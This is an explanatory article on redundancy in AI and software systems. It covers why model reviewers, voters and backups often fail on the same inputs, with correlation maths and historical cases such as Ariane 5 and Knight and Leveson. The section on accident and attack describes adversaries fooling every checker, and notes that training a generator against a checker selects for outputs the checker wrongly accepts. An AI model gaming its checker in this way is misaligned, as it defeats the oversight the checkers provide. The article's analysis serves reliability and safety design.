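# Redundancy in AI Systems: When Checkers and Backups Fail Together, and How to Make Them Fail Differently

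## What is redundancy in an AI system, and why does it matter how the parts fail?

Redundancy in an AI system means using more than one part for a task, so that the system can keep working if one fails. Several models may answer the same question and vote, a second model may check the first one's work, or a spare may take over when the main model fails. Engineers have built redundancy into computers for more than sixty years, and developers now apply it to language models, for instance by having one model write code and another review it. The benefit depends on whether the parts make different mistakes, because a reviewer that misses every mistake the writer makes will make the system more expensive without making it more reliable.

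*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such a review on 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems, using two coding models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. One model wrote a program. The other, which could not run any code, read the problem and the draft and returned a final version, which was then checked against hidden tests.

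Claude's drafts passed the tests on 106 problems and failed on ten. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, reviewed the drafts and fixed three of the ten. In one of these, for a problem labelled abc394_f, Claude's program counted components where the problem called for a step-by-step calculation over a tree, and GPT-5.5 replaced the method. The other seven programs still failed after the review. The counts don't show whether GPT-5.5 missed the faults in those seven or found them and repaired them badly, but either way the user gets a wrong program that has been reviewed.

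GPT-5.5's review also broke 13 of Claude's working programs, in one case by replacing a correct method for computing medians with one that failed. Overall, the pass rate fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. When the roles were reversed, Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing drafts and broke five working ones, raising the pass rate from 71.6% to 89.7%. Much of the difference is probably because Claude was the stronger programmer on these problems. The reviewer also had to return a whole program instead of a verdict, which encourages rewriting.

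### Failure modes and shared failures

The model that writes the program is the generator, the part that produces an answer, plan or action. The reviewer is the checker, the part that accepts or rejects the generator's output (papers also call it a verifier, judge or monitor). A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong or harmful output, and raises a false alarm when it rejects a good one. The seven surviving errors are in effect false acceptances. The 13 ruined programs are the closest this experiment comes to false alarms, but ruining them did more harm than simply rejecting them would have.

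A failure mode is a kind of input or condition on which a part goes wrong, together with the way it goes wrong. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) define a program's failure set as all the possible inputs it handles wrongly. The program's chance of failing is the total probability, in actual use, of the inputs in that set. Adding a second program can help only on inputs that are in one program's failure set but not the other's. Diversity, in this sense, is the degree to which parts fail on different inputs, so two programs written in different languages by different authors have no diversity if their failure sets are the same. A reliability figure applies to a system in a particular setting, because if users start sending different inputs, more of them may fall in both failure sets even though neither program has changed.

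Conventional software generally either fails on a given input or doesn't, but a language model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared repeated reviews of the same material. Two fresh sessions of one Claude model both caught only about 52% of the planted errors that at least one of them caught, so a second review by the same model can catch errors the first missed. The overlap between sessions of different models was lower, between 37% and 46%.

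Two parts have independent failures if learning that one failed does not change the chance that the other failed. In Song's data, two AI reviewers missed more of the same errors than they would have if their failures were independent. The test used 30 pieces of material, made up of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with five errors planted in each, 150 in all. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, which had also generated the material, found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 and missed 65. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54. Adding a third reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, caught only two more. These counts come from an automatic matching program that Song did not audit by hand, and other runs of the same pairing found fewer errors, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

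A common cause is a single source that makes several parts fail together. The term comes from engineering. In its guidance, the US nuclear regulator, the NRC (2024), says the systems that fail this way are usually identical. It warns that a hidden design defect can survive all normal testing until an unusual plant condition triggers it in every redundant copy. For AI models, the shared source may be overlapping training data, a common base model, or a single sensor that feeds them all.

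### Votes, vetoes and backups

Designers combine redundant parts in three basic ways, and each has its own weak point.

In a vote, several parts do the same task and the system takes the majority answer. Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, analysed three identical hardware modules feeding a circuit that outputs the majority answer, an idea they credit to John von Neumann. If each module works with probability R, the modules fail independently and the voting circuit never fails, then the trio works with probability 3R² − 2R³. Modules that are 90% reliable make a trio that is 97.2% reliable. Voting gains nothing when the modules are 50% reliable, and it lowers reliability when they are below 50%. Modules that are 40% reliable, for example, make a trio that is 35.2% reliable.

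The voter can fail too. Lyons and Vanderkulk calculated that a computer with a 37% chance of surviving its mission could reach 95% if its designers split it into 67 modules and triplicated each one with its own voting circuits, using 3.2 times as much equipment. Splitting the computer further improves reliability only until the voting circuits become so numerous that their own failures dominate, after which reliability falls towards zero.

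A vote fails when a majority agrees on the same wrong answer. In hardware with a one-bit output, any two wrong modules agree automatically. Models that produce longer answers can be wrong in different ways, and then no majority forms, which at least warns the operator that something is wrong. But two correct answers may also differ in form, so someone has to decide what counts as agreement.

In a chain, an output must get past every layer, and any layer can stop it. A harmful output gets through only if all the checkers falsely accept it, while a good output fails to get through if even one of them raises a false alarm. Adding a layer with a veto can therefore only lower the rate of false acceptances or leave it where it was, and can only raise the rate of false alarms or leave it where it was. Suppose each checker passes 10% of harmful outputs and stops 5% of good ones:

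| Arrangement | Harmful outputs passed | Good outputs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 10% | 5% |
| Two checkers, independent failures | 1% | 9.75% |
| Five checkers, independent failures | 0.001% | 22.6% |
| Two checkers, failing on the same inputs | 10% | 5% |

In the last row, the second checker costs money and changes nothing. Even in the second row, it may not be worth adding when harmful outputs are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 outputs are harmful, it stops nine more of them but also blocks about 4,700 more good ones. Operators who face that many false alarms tend to make the checkers less strict, which loses some of the protection. Language models are prone to false alarms. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that more elaborate review prompts can make a model more likely to criticise correct code.

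A backup takes over when the main part fails. For this to work, something must detect the failure, and the backup must still work under the conditions that caused it. The Ariane 5 rocket lacked such a backup on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It carried two units that measured its attitude and motion, one active and one on standby. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the units had identical hardware and software, nearly all of it taken from Ariane 4. One routine tried to convert a value related to horizontal velocity into an integer. On Ariane 5's trajectory the value grew too large, the conversion produced an error, and the processor shut itself down, as the specification required.

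The standby unit failed first. The active one failed about 0.05 seconds later, according to the timeline that the Universität Bielefeld reproduces. It then began sending diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data, and the rocket veered off course and broke up. Neither unit had a physical fault. Both failed because of a routine that served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The shutdown rule made sense for random hardware failures, where an error means that one unit has broken and the other is probably fine. The Board traced the rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for such failures.

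Identical copies can sometimes protect against software faults. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software on loosely coupled machines and survived 82% of software failures. Many of the faults appeared only in a particular state of the operating system, and the two machines were rarely in the same state. On Ariane 5, by contrast, both units experienced the same motion at the same moment.

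### From triplicated circuits to language models

Lyons and Vanderkulk considered components that fail permanently, and assumed that they fail independently. A design fault breaks that assumption because every copy contains it. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are design faults. In the 1970s researchers responded with two schemes that use differently built programs for the same task. In one of them, Brian Randell's recovery blocks (1975), one program runs and a test examines its result. If the result fails, the system returns to its earlier state and tries another program. This combines a checker with a backup, but if the test accepts a wrong result, the backup never runs.

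Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed the other scheme, N-version programming, in the late 1970s. Two or more teams write programs from the same specification without contact with each other, all the programs run in parallel, and a vote decides the output (Baudry and Monperrus, *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, 2014). The proposal relies on the expectation that people who work separately will rarely make the same mistake.

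That expectation confuses teams working independently with programs failing independently, two meanings of "independent" that Littlewood and colleagues separate. Managers can make teams work independently by keeping them in different buildings and giving them different tools. The teams may then write programs that differ internally, and those programs may fail on different inputs, but neither result is guaranteed. Only the difference in failures protects anyone. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independent failures experimentally in 1986, it did not hold.

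Companies have disagreed about whether to use diverse software. Airbus used it in the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it judged that keeping teams apart would restrict communication between software and system engineers, and that communication helps protect against mistakes in the requirements. Both companies used more than one type of processor in their redundant hardware. As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure attributed to software design faults in a system with diverse programs. They thought diversity had probably contributed to this record but could not tell how much.

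Machine-learning researchers use the same principle in ensembles, which combine the outputs of several trained models, and Song extends it to language models that review one another's work. A project manager can keep two human teams apart, but a company that buys models from two developers has no such control, and Song points out that different developers don't guarantee different training data. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI code review, cites research in which tests written by language models clustered around the errors that such models make, while human programmers' errors were much more varied. A program can therefore pass such tests and still contain the mistakes people make.

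### Accident and attack

In the examples so far, such as the contest problems and the rocket's trajectory, nobody chose the inputs to exploit the system's weaknesses. The chance of a joint failure then depends on how often inputs fall in the overlap between the failure sets. If two models fail together on one request in a million, most users will never make such a request.

An attacker can choose adversarial inputs, which are altered on purpose to make a model fail. One request on which both models fail is enough, because the attacker can send it repeatedly. The average rate of shared failure is therefore a poor measure of safety against an attacker, and a more useful measure is how much effort it takes to find such a request. Diversity among the parts can still help, since an input that defeats one checker may not defeat the next. How much it helps depends on whether the attacker knows about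 all the parts and can target them together.

Baudry and Monperrus recount that interest in software diversity revived in the late 1990s, with security as its goal. One system they describe, by Oberheide and colleagues, sent suspicious files to several antivirus engines at once. It detected 98% of 7,220 malware samples and did better than a single engine in 35% of cases. That is good evidence about a fixed collection of files, but not about a new virus whose author tests it against all the same engines before releasing it.

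The arrangement of the parts affects what an attacker has to do. An attacker can defeat a vote by fooling a majority of the parts. In a chain, an attacker must fool every layer to get a harmful output released, but can disrupt the service by setting off a single false alarm. A shutdown rule like Ariane's would let an attacker disable both units with one input.

A system can face this kind of pressure even when nobody intends harm. If training rewards a generator for outputs that its checker accepts, it also selects for outputs that the checker accepts by mistake.

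## How much protection is left when failures are correlated?

In the earlier examples, paired checkers failed either independently or on exactly the same inputs. Most real pairs fall between these extremes, depending on how often each checker fails and how strongly their failures are correlated.

### Two parts

Suppose one part fails on a share p₁ of inputs and another on a share p₂. Score each part 1 on an input where it fails and 0 where it works. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both parts fail, so its average over all inputs is the joint failure rate. If the failures are independent, that average is p₁p₂. Otherwise it differs from p₁p₂ by an amount that statisticians call the covariance. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two scores gives the error correlation, ρ. A score that equals 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so:

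joint failure rate = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. The joint failure rate is at most min(p₁, p₂), because two parts can't fail together more often than the more reliable one fails alone. It is at least max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1), because the failures have to overlap if the two error rates add up to more than 100%.

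Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply this formula to pairs of language models that judge the same claims. They take error rates of 10% and 5% as an example, for which the joint failure rate is 0.5% if the failures are independent and 5% at worst. The formula fills in the values between:

| Error correlation | Both parts fail | Share of the better part's failures that the other part shares |
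|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 49% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the second part misses half of the failures it is there to catch. The correlation can't reach 1 in this example because parts with different error rates can't have identical sets of failures. Its maximum is 0.69, at which the weaker part catches none of the better part's failures. Gorbett and colleagues therefore divide each measured correlation by its maximum.

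For checkers, the calculation has to be done twice, once on harmful outputs and once on good ones. Because either checker can block an output, a designer wants them to miss different harmful outputs but raise false alarms on the same good ones. At a correlation of 0.3, two checkers that each stop 5% of good outputs together stop 8.3%, compared with the earlier 9.75% for independent false alarms. The correlation may well differ between harmful and good outputs. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) allows for this in a model fitted to the votes of 28 language models, and uses it to choose how many votes a committee should require when false acceptances and false alarms aren't equally bad.

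### Accuracy or diversity?

A designer backing up a system with a 10% error rate may have to choose between a more accurate partner and one whose failures are less correlated with the system's. If the partner has a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.3, both fail on about 2.5% of inputs. If it has a 15% error rate and a correlation of 0.1, both fail on about 2.6%, so the lower correlation doesn't quite make up for the higher error rate. The weaker partner would do better only if its correlation were below about 0.09. A partner that fails on more than a quarter of inputs couldn't match the 5% one even if its failures were fully independent, since 10% of 25% is already 2.5%.

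Gorbett and colleagues found a case where better accuracy accounted for nearly all the reduction in shared errors. They read each model's verdict on a claim in two ways: from its yes-or-no output, and with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. They set both readings to accept the same share of claims. Both outputs in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims, while both probes in a pair (using the simpler of two kinds) accepted 9.1%. The first term of the formula fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, but the correlation term only fell from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors. Only the probes had the advantage of training on labelled examples, so the comparison doesn't show that reading a model's internal activity is better in itself.

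They also remark that the correlation term is often the smaller of the two. That depends heavily on the error rates. For two parts with the same error rate p, the correlation term is the smaller one only if p is above ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 23% at a correlation of 0.3. Most systems that anyone would rely on fail far less often than that, and for them the correlation term dominates:

| Error rate of each part | Both fail, independent | Both fail, ρ = 0.1 | Both fail, ρ = 0.3 |
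|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.31% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.030% |

In the bottom row, a correlation of 0.3 makes joint failures 300 times as common as they would be if the parts failed independently. When one of two equal parts has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is p + ρ(1 − p), which is close to ρ when failures are rare. The second part then prevents only about a fraction 1 − ρ of the failures. An engineer who multiplies two small error rates to get a tiny one is relying almost entirely on the assumption of independence.

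### Majority votes and the jury theorem

The idea that a majority vote can be more reliable than the individual voters goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. In 1785 he considered a group voting between two options, one of them correct. If each voter independently has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half, then a larger group (of odd size) is more likely to choose correctly, with a probability that approaches 100% as the group grows. With p at 60%, three voters are right 64.8% of the time, nine voters 73%, and 101 voters about 98%.

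If each voter is independently right with probability p, adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the outcome only if the group was split by a single vote. In that case, one vote decides the result and the others are tied. The new pair corrects a wrong result if the deciding voter was wrong and both newcomers are right, which has probability (1 − p)p². It overturns a right result with probability p(1 − p)². The first probability is larger whenever p is above one half, so each added pair helps on balance.

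Multiplying the probabilities like this is valid only if the votes are independent. Keeping voters apart doesn't guarantee independence, just as keeping software teams apart didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that separated voters may still have seen the same misleading evidence.

Suppose that a set of models faces two kinds of question. On three quarters of the questions each model is right 95% of the time, and on the remaining quarter, which contain some trap, each is right 40% of the time. Within each kind the models err independently. A single model is right on 81.3% of all questions, well above one half, and a vote of three does slightly better, at 83.3%. But nine voters get 81.7%, and 101 voters get 75.5%. The large vote is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the ones with a trap, so its accuracy sinks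 towards 75%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general version: as voters are added, the accuracy of the majority approaches the share of situations in which a typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong. (A situation in which voters are right exactly half the time counts for half.)

### The effective number of votes

Researchers often summarise the loss from correlation as an effective number of votes. Among k voters, the share who are right varies from question to question. If each voter is right with probability p and every pair has error correlation ρ, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. For n independent voters it is p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would vary just as much:

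effective number of votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Voters | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates that a panel of nine language models was worth about 2.2 independent votes. If the correlation is negative, the effective number of votes is larger than the actual number. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) recounts a 1992 result by Ladha that negative dependence can even raise the accuracy of a majority that includes poorly informed voters.

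The formula for effective votes matches only the spread of the vote share, so a group with 3.3 effective votes can be less accurate than three independent voters. If each voter is right 90% of the time, three independent voters get 2.8% of questions wrong. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) models correlated voters by letting their shared chance of being right vary between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. At a correlation of 0.3, three such voters get 7.3% wrong, and an unlimited number of them, which counts as 3.3 effective votes, still gets about 4.5% wrong. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives a similar lower limit on the error rate from a bell-curve model of shared errors. This limit falls to zero as the correlation disappears and rises to a single voter's error rate as the correlation approaches 1. In the example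 with trap questions, each added voter increases the effective number of votes even as the vote becomes less accurate.

The formula also assumes that all voters are equally accurate. When they aren't, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best model alone, even without any correlation. If one model is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, all independently, the majority is right 88.9% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the strong one.

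Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found the same effect in practice. Across all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models, the majority vote was on average ten percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on a hard set of questions, and two points less accurate on an easier one. Mixing models seems to help modestly when they are about equally accurate. Among models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%, three votes from different models were on average 2.7 points more accurate than three votes from the best single model. The error correlation was 0.42 for the mixed group and 0.80 for the repeated answers. On a mathematics benchmark where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage shrank to two points and was no longer statistically significant.

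### A ceiling for every way of choosing

A vote is only one way to use a pool of models. A router sends each question to the model that seems best suited. A cascade tries a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one if the first answer seems uncertain. All three methods return an answer that one of the models produced, which by itself limits how accurate they can be.

Let β be the all-fail rate, the share of questions on which every member is wrong. The system picks one of its members' answers, so it gets all of these questions wrong and its accuracy is at most 1 − β. Only a perfect chooser, which picks a right answer whenever one exists, reaches this ceiling. Chen gives this proof and notes that the idea predates language models.

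The most such a system can gain over its best member is therefore that member's error rate minus β, the all-fail rate. If the best model fails on 10% of questions and every model fails on 4%, perfect routing gains six percentage points. A low all-fail rate doesn't guarantee a large gain, because the best model may already be nearly as accurate as perfect routing. A real system may also fall well short of perfect routing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

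The proof doesn't cover systems that compose a new answer from their members' attempts. When one coding model rewrites another's program, as in the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, the result may be correct even if neither model would have solved the problem alone. But in a chain where any checker can veto an output, the all-fail rate on harmful outputs equals the chain's false acceptance rate, rather than just setting a limit.

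### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

With two parts, the error rates and the correlation determine the joint failure rate completely. With three or more they no longer determine the all-fail rate, even if someone has measured the correlation of every pair exactly. Chen proves this with an example of three parts that each fail half the time. Call them A, B and C, and divide the inputs into four equally common kinds:

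| Kind of input | Parts that fail in system 1 | Parts that fail in system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | none | A, B and C |
| Second quarter | A and B | A |
| Third quarter | A and C | B |
| Fourth quarter | B and C | C |

In both systems, each part fails on half of the inputs, and each pair of parts fails together on a quarter of them. Two independent parts would also fail together on a quarter (½ × ½), so every pairwise correlation is zero. But the all-fail rate is 0 in system 1 and 1/4 in system 2. It would be 1/8 if the three parts were independent as a group, like three coin tosses. Testing the parts only in pairs would not distinguish these three cases.

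Which system is better depends on how the designer combines the parts. In a chain of checkers, system 1 stops every harmful input, while system 2 lets a quarter of them through. In a majority vote, system 1 is wrong on three quarters of the inputs, because two of its parts are wrong on each of them, while system 2 is wrong on only a quarter.

The same trade-off holds for any three parts whose wrong answers agree. The vote's error rate is the sum of the joint failure rates of the three pairs, minus twice the rate at which all three parts fail. The subtraction is needed because an input on which all three fail is counted three times in the sum, once for each pair, but causes only one wrong vote. An input on which exactly two fail is counted once. If the pairwise rates stay fixed, a higher all-fail rate therefore makes the vote better and the chain worse.

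This can matter a lot at realistic error rates. Suppose three parts each fail on 10% of inputs, with a correlation of 0.3 between every pair. Each pair then fails together on 3.7% of inputs, so the three pairwise rates sum to 11.1%, and all three parts can fail together on anywhere from 0 to 3.7% of inputs. The majority vote's error rate is the sum minus twice the all-fail rate, so it lies between 3.7% and 11.1%. Voting could therefore remove nearly two thirds of a single part's errors or be less accurate than using that part alone.

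Pairwise correlation becomes a worse guide to the all-fail rate as the pool grows. Suppose that 1% of inputs have some property that makes every part fail, and that on the rest each part fails independently 9.1% of the time. Each part then has an error rate of 10%, and the pairwise correlation is only 0.09. Two parts both fail on 1.8% of inputs and three all fail on 1.07%, but after that the all-fail rate stays at almost exactly 1% however many parts the designer adds. Analysts sometimes estimate this rate from pairwise correlations by assuming that the parts share a difficulty score with a bell-shaped distribution. Chen proves that in a case like this one, the estimate keeps falling towards zero as the pool grows, while the true rate levels off. For 67 language models on a mathematics benchmark, an estimate of this kind predicted that all of them would fail on about seven of 330 problems,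 but they all failed on 17.

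## Why do systems built separately still fail on the same inputs?

In the example with trap questions, the models failed together because the same questions were hard for all of them. Researchers found a similar pattern in human-written programs in the 1980s, when engineers were already relying on N-version programming. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and others had proposed the method for systems that shut down nuclear reactors.

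### One specification, 27 programs

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from one specification. The task, which came from an aerospace company, was to read simulated radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. To be accepted, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared 241 results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any discrepancy as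 a failure.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two of those inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed at once.

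The overlap varied a lot from pair to pair. Program 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times, and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have coincided about twice. They coincided 325 times, an error correlation of 0.22. Program 25, also from Irvine, failed on only 97 inputs, but program 3 failed on 94 of those, so it would have been nearly useless as a backup for program 25. Program 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same input as a program from Virginia.

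Knight and Leveson describe the shared faults as generally more obscure than the others. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but at limited precision they can disagree in borderline cases. The programs also had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second possibility. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of the inputs where the second did. The specification did not cause either mistake.

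About half of the faults found involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong. They also suggest that compilers and tests may catch most individual slips but miss the shared misunderstandings. When they asked the programmers which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar.

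The same data show that redundancy helped considerably. The published counts imply that, averaged over all 2,925 possible trios of the 27 programs, a majority vote failed on about 37 inputs per million, compared with 702 for a single program. That is a 19-fold improvement, which Littlewood and colleagues round to an order of magnitude. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been about 640-fold.

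A particular trio could be much worse than average. Any trio that includes programs 3 and 20 fails on at least 325 inputs, and 19 of the 27 programs fail less often than that on their own. A company that pays for three versions gets only one trio, which may be one of the bad ones.

### The dispute with N-version advocates

Algirdas Avizienis, who had co-invented N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected that the experiment had not used the method properly. They called the programming process casual and the problem small, and thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. His group also pointed to a UCLA project in which six teams wrote flight-control programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

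Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that a count of identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. In their own experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code had made programs fail on the same inputs. They found no evidence that the UCLA group had tested whether programs failed independently. A NASA-led study that Kelly took part in had tested this, using 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and it also rejected independence.

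Knight and Leveson also defended the quality of their programs, which failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly (though Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs). And they argued that the UCLA specification left the teams little room to differ, because it was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms.

Joseph's objection to how Knight and Leveson counted failures is harder to dismiss. They treated a vote as failed whenever a majority of the programs were wrong, but if those programs give different wrong answers, no wrong answer wins the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too. Whether a missing answer matters depends on the application. Swedish State Railways ran two programs in its signalling around Gothenburg and turned the signals red if the programs disagreed, but a flight-control computer has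 to keep issuing commands.

The critics had no experimental evidence that a stricter process reduces correlated failures. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs.

### Why keeping teams apart is not enough

In 1985 David Eckhardt and L. D. Lee published a model in which failures coincide even if the teams have no influence on each other. The model uses the population of all programs that a team might write for a given specification, some more likely than others. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the chance that a program picked at random from this population fails on x.

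Two isolated teams amount to two independent picks. On a particular input x, the chance that both programs fail is therefore θ(x) × θ(x), so for any one input the failures really are independent. But nobody knows which input will come next, so the joint failure rate is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

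joint failure rate = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E is the average over inputs, and E[θ] is the failure rate of a single program. The first term is what an engineer gets by multiplying the two failure rates. The second term measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with a system that has only five possible inputs:

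| Input | How often it occurs | Difficulty θ | Contribution to one program's failure rate | Contribution to the joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00144 |
| 4 | 0.45% | 0.7 | 0.00315 | 0.002205 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.3 | 0.00015 | 0.000045 |
| All inputs | 100% | | 0.0058 | 0.0037 |

An engineer who assumed the programs fail independently would square 0.0058 and estimate the chance that both fail at 0.0000336. The actual chance is 0.0037, which is 110 times as high. If one program fails, the chance that the other also fails is 0.0037/0.0058, or 64%. The first failure is evidence that the input is one of the rare, difficult ones, but it doesn't cause the second failure.

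*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) gives the example of software landing an aircraft in severe wind shear, which is harder for everyone to program correctly than straight and level flight. The same reasoning applies to hardware, and R. P. Hughes developed a similar model for it in 1987. Suppose an emergency cooling system has two pumps of the same type, and each fails 10% of the time. If one condition in ten is so stressful that every such pump fails, and none fails otherwise, then the second pump does not make the system more reliable.

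The difficulty of an input depends on how people develop the programs, so better tools or training would change it. The model also describes an average pair, and actual pairs can differ widely. In the five-input example, two of the four possible programs fail on exactly the same inputs, while others have no failures in common.

Estimating θ for a new project would require many separately written programs, which no ordinary project has. The model therefore explains why multiplying failure rates is wrong, but an engineer can't use it to calculate the right number. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the reliability of the actual pair.

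### When different methods make different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all teams draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty for each input, θA(x) or θB(x), and the chance that both programs fail on x is θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over inputs gives:

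joint failure rate = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance replaces the variance, and it is negative when inputs that are hard under one method tend to be easy under the other. The programs then fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose half of all inputs depend on geometry and half on timing. Programs written with method A fail on 18% of the geometry inputs and 2% of the timing inputs, while programs written with method B fail on 2% and 18%. Both methods produce programs that fail on 10% of inputs overall.

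| Pair | Both fail on geometry inputs | Both fail on timing inputs | Both fail overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programs by method A | 3.24% | 0.04% | 1.64% |
| One by method A, one by method B | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Independent failures | | | 1% |

Mixing methods can help even when the covariance isn't negative. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, θAθB is never greater than the average of θA² and θB². A mixed pair is therefore expected to do at least as well as the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. If those two pairs are equally good, mixing can't hurt on average, and it helps whenever the methods differ in which inputs they make difficult.

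Pairing method A with method B can still hurt if B is much less reliable, because the lost accuracy can outweigh the benefit of diversity. Littlewood and colleagues add that two mediocre methods that are different enough can make a better pair than the two best methods.

These results apply to systems that fail only when every program fails. A majority vote of three programs fails when any two of them fail, and Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for such votes. Even when three methods have equal average reliability, a trio that mixes them can do worse than a trio built with one method.

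Evidence for negative covariance is thin. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in data from the Knight and Leveson experiment and a negative one in data from a study with deliberately planted errors. Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived, and establishing it took 13 programs written by one method and 29 by the other. Managers have good reason to force teams to work differently, but they have no basis for claiming that the joint failure rate is below the product of the individual rates.

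### What happens as programs become more reliable?

Littlewood also asked whether joint failures become rarer as quickly as other failures when the individual programs improve. If better development mainly removed faults unique to one program, shared faults would make up a growing share of the rest, and redundancy would become less useful when reliability mattered most.

Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, studied this with programs from the UVa Online Judge, a website where people around the world submit solutions to programming problems. The first problem he analysed uses sequences that start from a number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. Given two numbers, a program must find the longest such sequence for any starting value between them. He tested each program on all 2,500 pairs of numbers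 from 1 to 50.

The most common mistake in first attempts by 13,575 programmers was to assume that the first number of a pair would be the smaller one. The specification didn't guarantee this order, but the smaller number came first in both of its sample inputs. Counting only the classified types of failure, about a third of first attempts contained this fault.

To simulate better development, van der Meulen removed the least reliable programs from the pool step by step. At each step he divided the failure rate of a single program by the rate at which a random pair failed together. For unreliable pools, this ratio was close to what independent failures would produce. It levelled off at around 100 for pools with a failure rate below about 0.5%.

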